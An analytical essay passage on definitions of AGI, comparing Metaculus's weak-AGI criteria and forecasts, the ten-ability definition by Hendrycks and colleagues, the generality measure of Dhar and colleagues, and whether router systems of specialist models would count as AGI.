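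Fine-tuning is a harder case because the clause restricts how developers assemble a system, while much of their preparation takes place in training. The software researcher Andy Matuschak was fairly confident that a specially fine-tuned GPT-4 could pass every weak-AGI test except the Atari game, for which it was too slow. Such a model would be a single network with one set of weights and no identifiable sub-system made for the SAT. It would satisfy a literal reading of the clause even if the developer had trained it for these tests and it was poor at everything else. But the clause also describes the aim as a single system "applicable to many problems", which a network trained for four tasks would not be.

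The clause does not mention outside tools. It would presumably allow a calculator, since calculators were not designed for the SAT. It excludes a program that plays *Montezuma's Revenge* whenever a language model calls it, even if the developer describes the program as a tool. The general-AI question explicitly allows robot hardware but does not specify how much control software may come with it.

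Traders on the prediction market Manifold disagreed about these requirements under the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. One thought that systems had met every requirement except the Turing test and unification, which the trader called "somewhat subjective". Another replied that no system had solved *Montezuma's Revenge* to the required standard. A third doubted that any developer would remove SAT questions from its training data just to meet Metaculus's criteria. If so, a model could answer every SAT question correctly and still fail under the original wording because its training data contained too many SAT exams.

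### The forecasts

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has moved back and forth. It was 14 October 2026 in December 2024 and 23 June 2028 by June 2026, although models had improved greatly in the meantime. One possible explanation is that forecasters had begun to pay more attention to the question's conditions, since it resolves only when someone shows that a model meets all of them.

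Both questions were still open in the latest forecasts that Metaculus published in the second half of 2026:

| Question | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | about 1,800 |
| General AI | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 | about 1,900 |

These dates are forecasts of when a system will meet the written criteria. A machine that could do most office work but had never assembled a model car would not settle the general-AI question. All the tests are short, so a system could also pass them and still be unable to manage a project that lasts weeks.

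### Ten abilities instead of four tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It divides thinking into ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

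| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The official website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only these two totals in August 2026, so the much stronger models released since GPT-5 have no official score.

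Hendrycks and colleagues specify abilities rather than fixed datasets because any dataset covers an ability incompletely, and companies sometimes "juice" their scores by training on material very close to the test. They supply sample questions, but answering all of them does not show that a system has the ability. They say testers should use the best tests available at the time, reword the questions, or write similar new ones. As with GSM1k, new or reworded questions protect better against memorized answers than against practice for a known form of question.

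Task-specific training is less of a problem when a definition names a broad ability. Training a model on every type of SAT question may teach it little else, but a developer who trained a model to do all the mathematics that an educated adult can do would have given it the ability itself. However, people must then judge whether a system has the ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may give different scores.

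The wording leaves open how much help a tester may give. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition does not specify whether prompted performance is enough. For instance, one of the reasoning tests is a card-sorting task in which the test-taker must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". If the tester's prompt explained how such tasks work and suggested a strategy, it would be unclear whether a good result should count.

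### Tools that hide a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. One of their two main examples is putting very long documents and records into a model's working memory because it can't store new long-term memories. They think this will fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. The other example is connecting models to search tools, partly because models do not reliably recall what they learned in training. They would accept some added components, such as a module that continually adjusted the model's weights to store what it had experienced.

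The forum post *A bad definition of AGI* objects that testers turn off external tools for the long-term memory tests, so GPT-5's score of zero is unsurprising. Its author accepts that some AGIs might score 100 percent but denies that every AGI must. A machine that relied on an excellent filing system might do everything an educated adult can do, but the definition would exclude it.

Banning tools makes sense if the aim is to find out which abilities a system has, just as a psychologist testing someone's memory takes away their notebook. The ban is harder to defend as a condition for AGI, because a machine whose workaround never failed in practice would be at no disadvantage. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether workarounds keep working on long and unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI's compaction feature, which summarizes old parts of a conversation, worked very well on ARC-AGI-3, but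 a run of those games is much shorter than a job.

### Generality as breadth and reliability

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence. They find that the model with the higher ARC-AGI score is often not the one whose answers people prefer. They also find that models rank differently on different practical tasks, such as answering questions and extracting names from text. This evidence is limited because people's preferences also reflect style, but it counts against treating a puzzle score as a general measure of usefulness.

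They propose to measure generality directly, as expected performance over a whole range of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here f is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. The formula has no term for how the model acquired its skill, whereas Chollet's measure penalizes skill that came from prior knowledge or practice.

The best argument for this view is that people who rely on an AI system need it to work on the tasks they bring to it. If it does thousands of different tasks well, they have no reason to care whether it reasoned each one out or was trained on it. A ban on task-specific training would then penalize developers for teaching useful skills. The ban might also be unnecessary, because training on a few tasks barely changes an average score over many.

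Suppose that Q contains 1,000 equally common tasks and that a model scores 40 percent on each. A benchmark publishes 20 of them, and the developer trains the model on those until it scores 100 percent, with no effect on the rest. The benchmark score rises from 40 to 100, but generality rises only from 40 to 41.2. On this view, the mistake was to use 20 fixed tasks to represent the whole range, and a developer who trained the model on all 1,000 tasks would deserve the full score.

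Dhar and colleagues add a measure of reliability, because two models can have the same average while one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails unpredictably. They calculate how widely a model's successes spread across levels of difficulty, and take a narrow spread as a sign of generality. This measure can mislead without the average. By their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores 3.46, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 scores only 0.11.

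A more serious problem is that somebody has to specify Q. Dhar and colleagues give the example of an engineer who prepares a robot only for handball and badminton and fails at polo, while another who prepares for all three sports succeeds. But the second engineer knew about polo in advance. If the next match is tennis, the example gives no reason to expect that engineer's robot to play well, and a test on unfamiliar tasks would be informative again. Dhar and colleagues reply that evaluators can add new tasks as they emerge. They also cite learning theory, which gives better guarantees for unseen tasks when a system has learned from many, but those guarantees apply to tasks from the same distribution.

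### A system that routes each question to a specialist

The definitions differ on whether AGI includes a system in which a small program reads each question and passes it to one of many specialist models, such as one for mathematics, one for common sense and one for video games.

Metaculus's unity clause would exclude this system if developers had built each specialist for one of the listed tests. The system might still show the suggested signs of unity, because a language model could read the game-playing program's records and report on its progress. If the specialists were broader, such as one for all of mathematics, the verdict would be less clear and might depend on a vote by the author and two experts.

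The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues would probably admit the system if it passed every test, because a specialist that really has an ability is not a workaround for lacking it. They also tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which OpenAI's software chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, so they evidently do not think routing disqualifies a system. Passing would be difficult, however, because many of the tests combine abilities. Answering questions about a film, for example, requires connecting sounds, images and earlier scenes, so separate specialists would need to share what each had learned.

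Under the AGI levels that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, the system would also qualify if it performed well across a wide enough range of tasks. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the researchers deliberately focused on what an AI can do rather than how it does it.

Dhar and colleagues' measure also allows the system and could rank it above a single general model. Suppose specialists solve 95 percent of the tasks correctly routed to them, the router picks the right specialist 98 percent of the time, and misrouted tasks always fail. Suppose also that the system solves 20 percent of tasks for which it has no specialist, and that the general model solves 75 percent of tasks of every kind.

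| Share of tasks that have a specialist | Router system | General model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 75% |
| 50% | 57% | 75% |

The router system leads as long as its developers have foreseen most of the tasks. If the mix changes so that they have foreseen only half of the tasks, it falls far behind. Testing on the old mix would not have revealed this.

Of these definitions, only Metaculus's depends on how developers built the system, which outsiders often cannot see. A company can sell a router and several specialist models under one name, behind one API. Forecasters would then have to rely on the company to disclose this, and under the Metaculus rules a credible statement from the company can be enough to settle the question.
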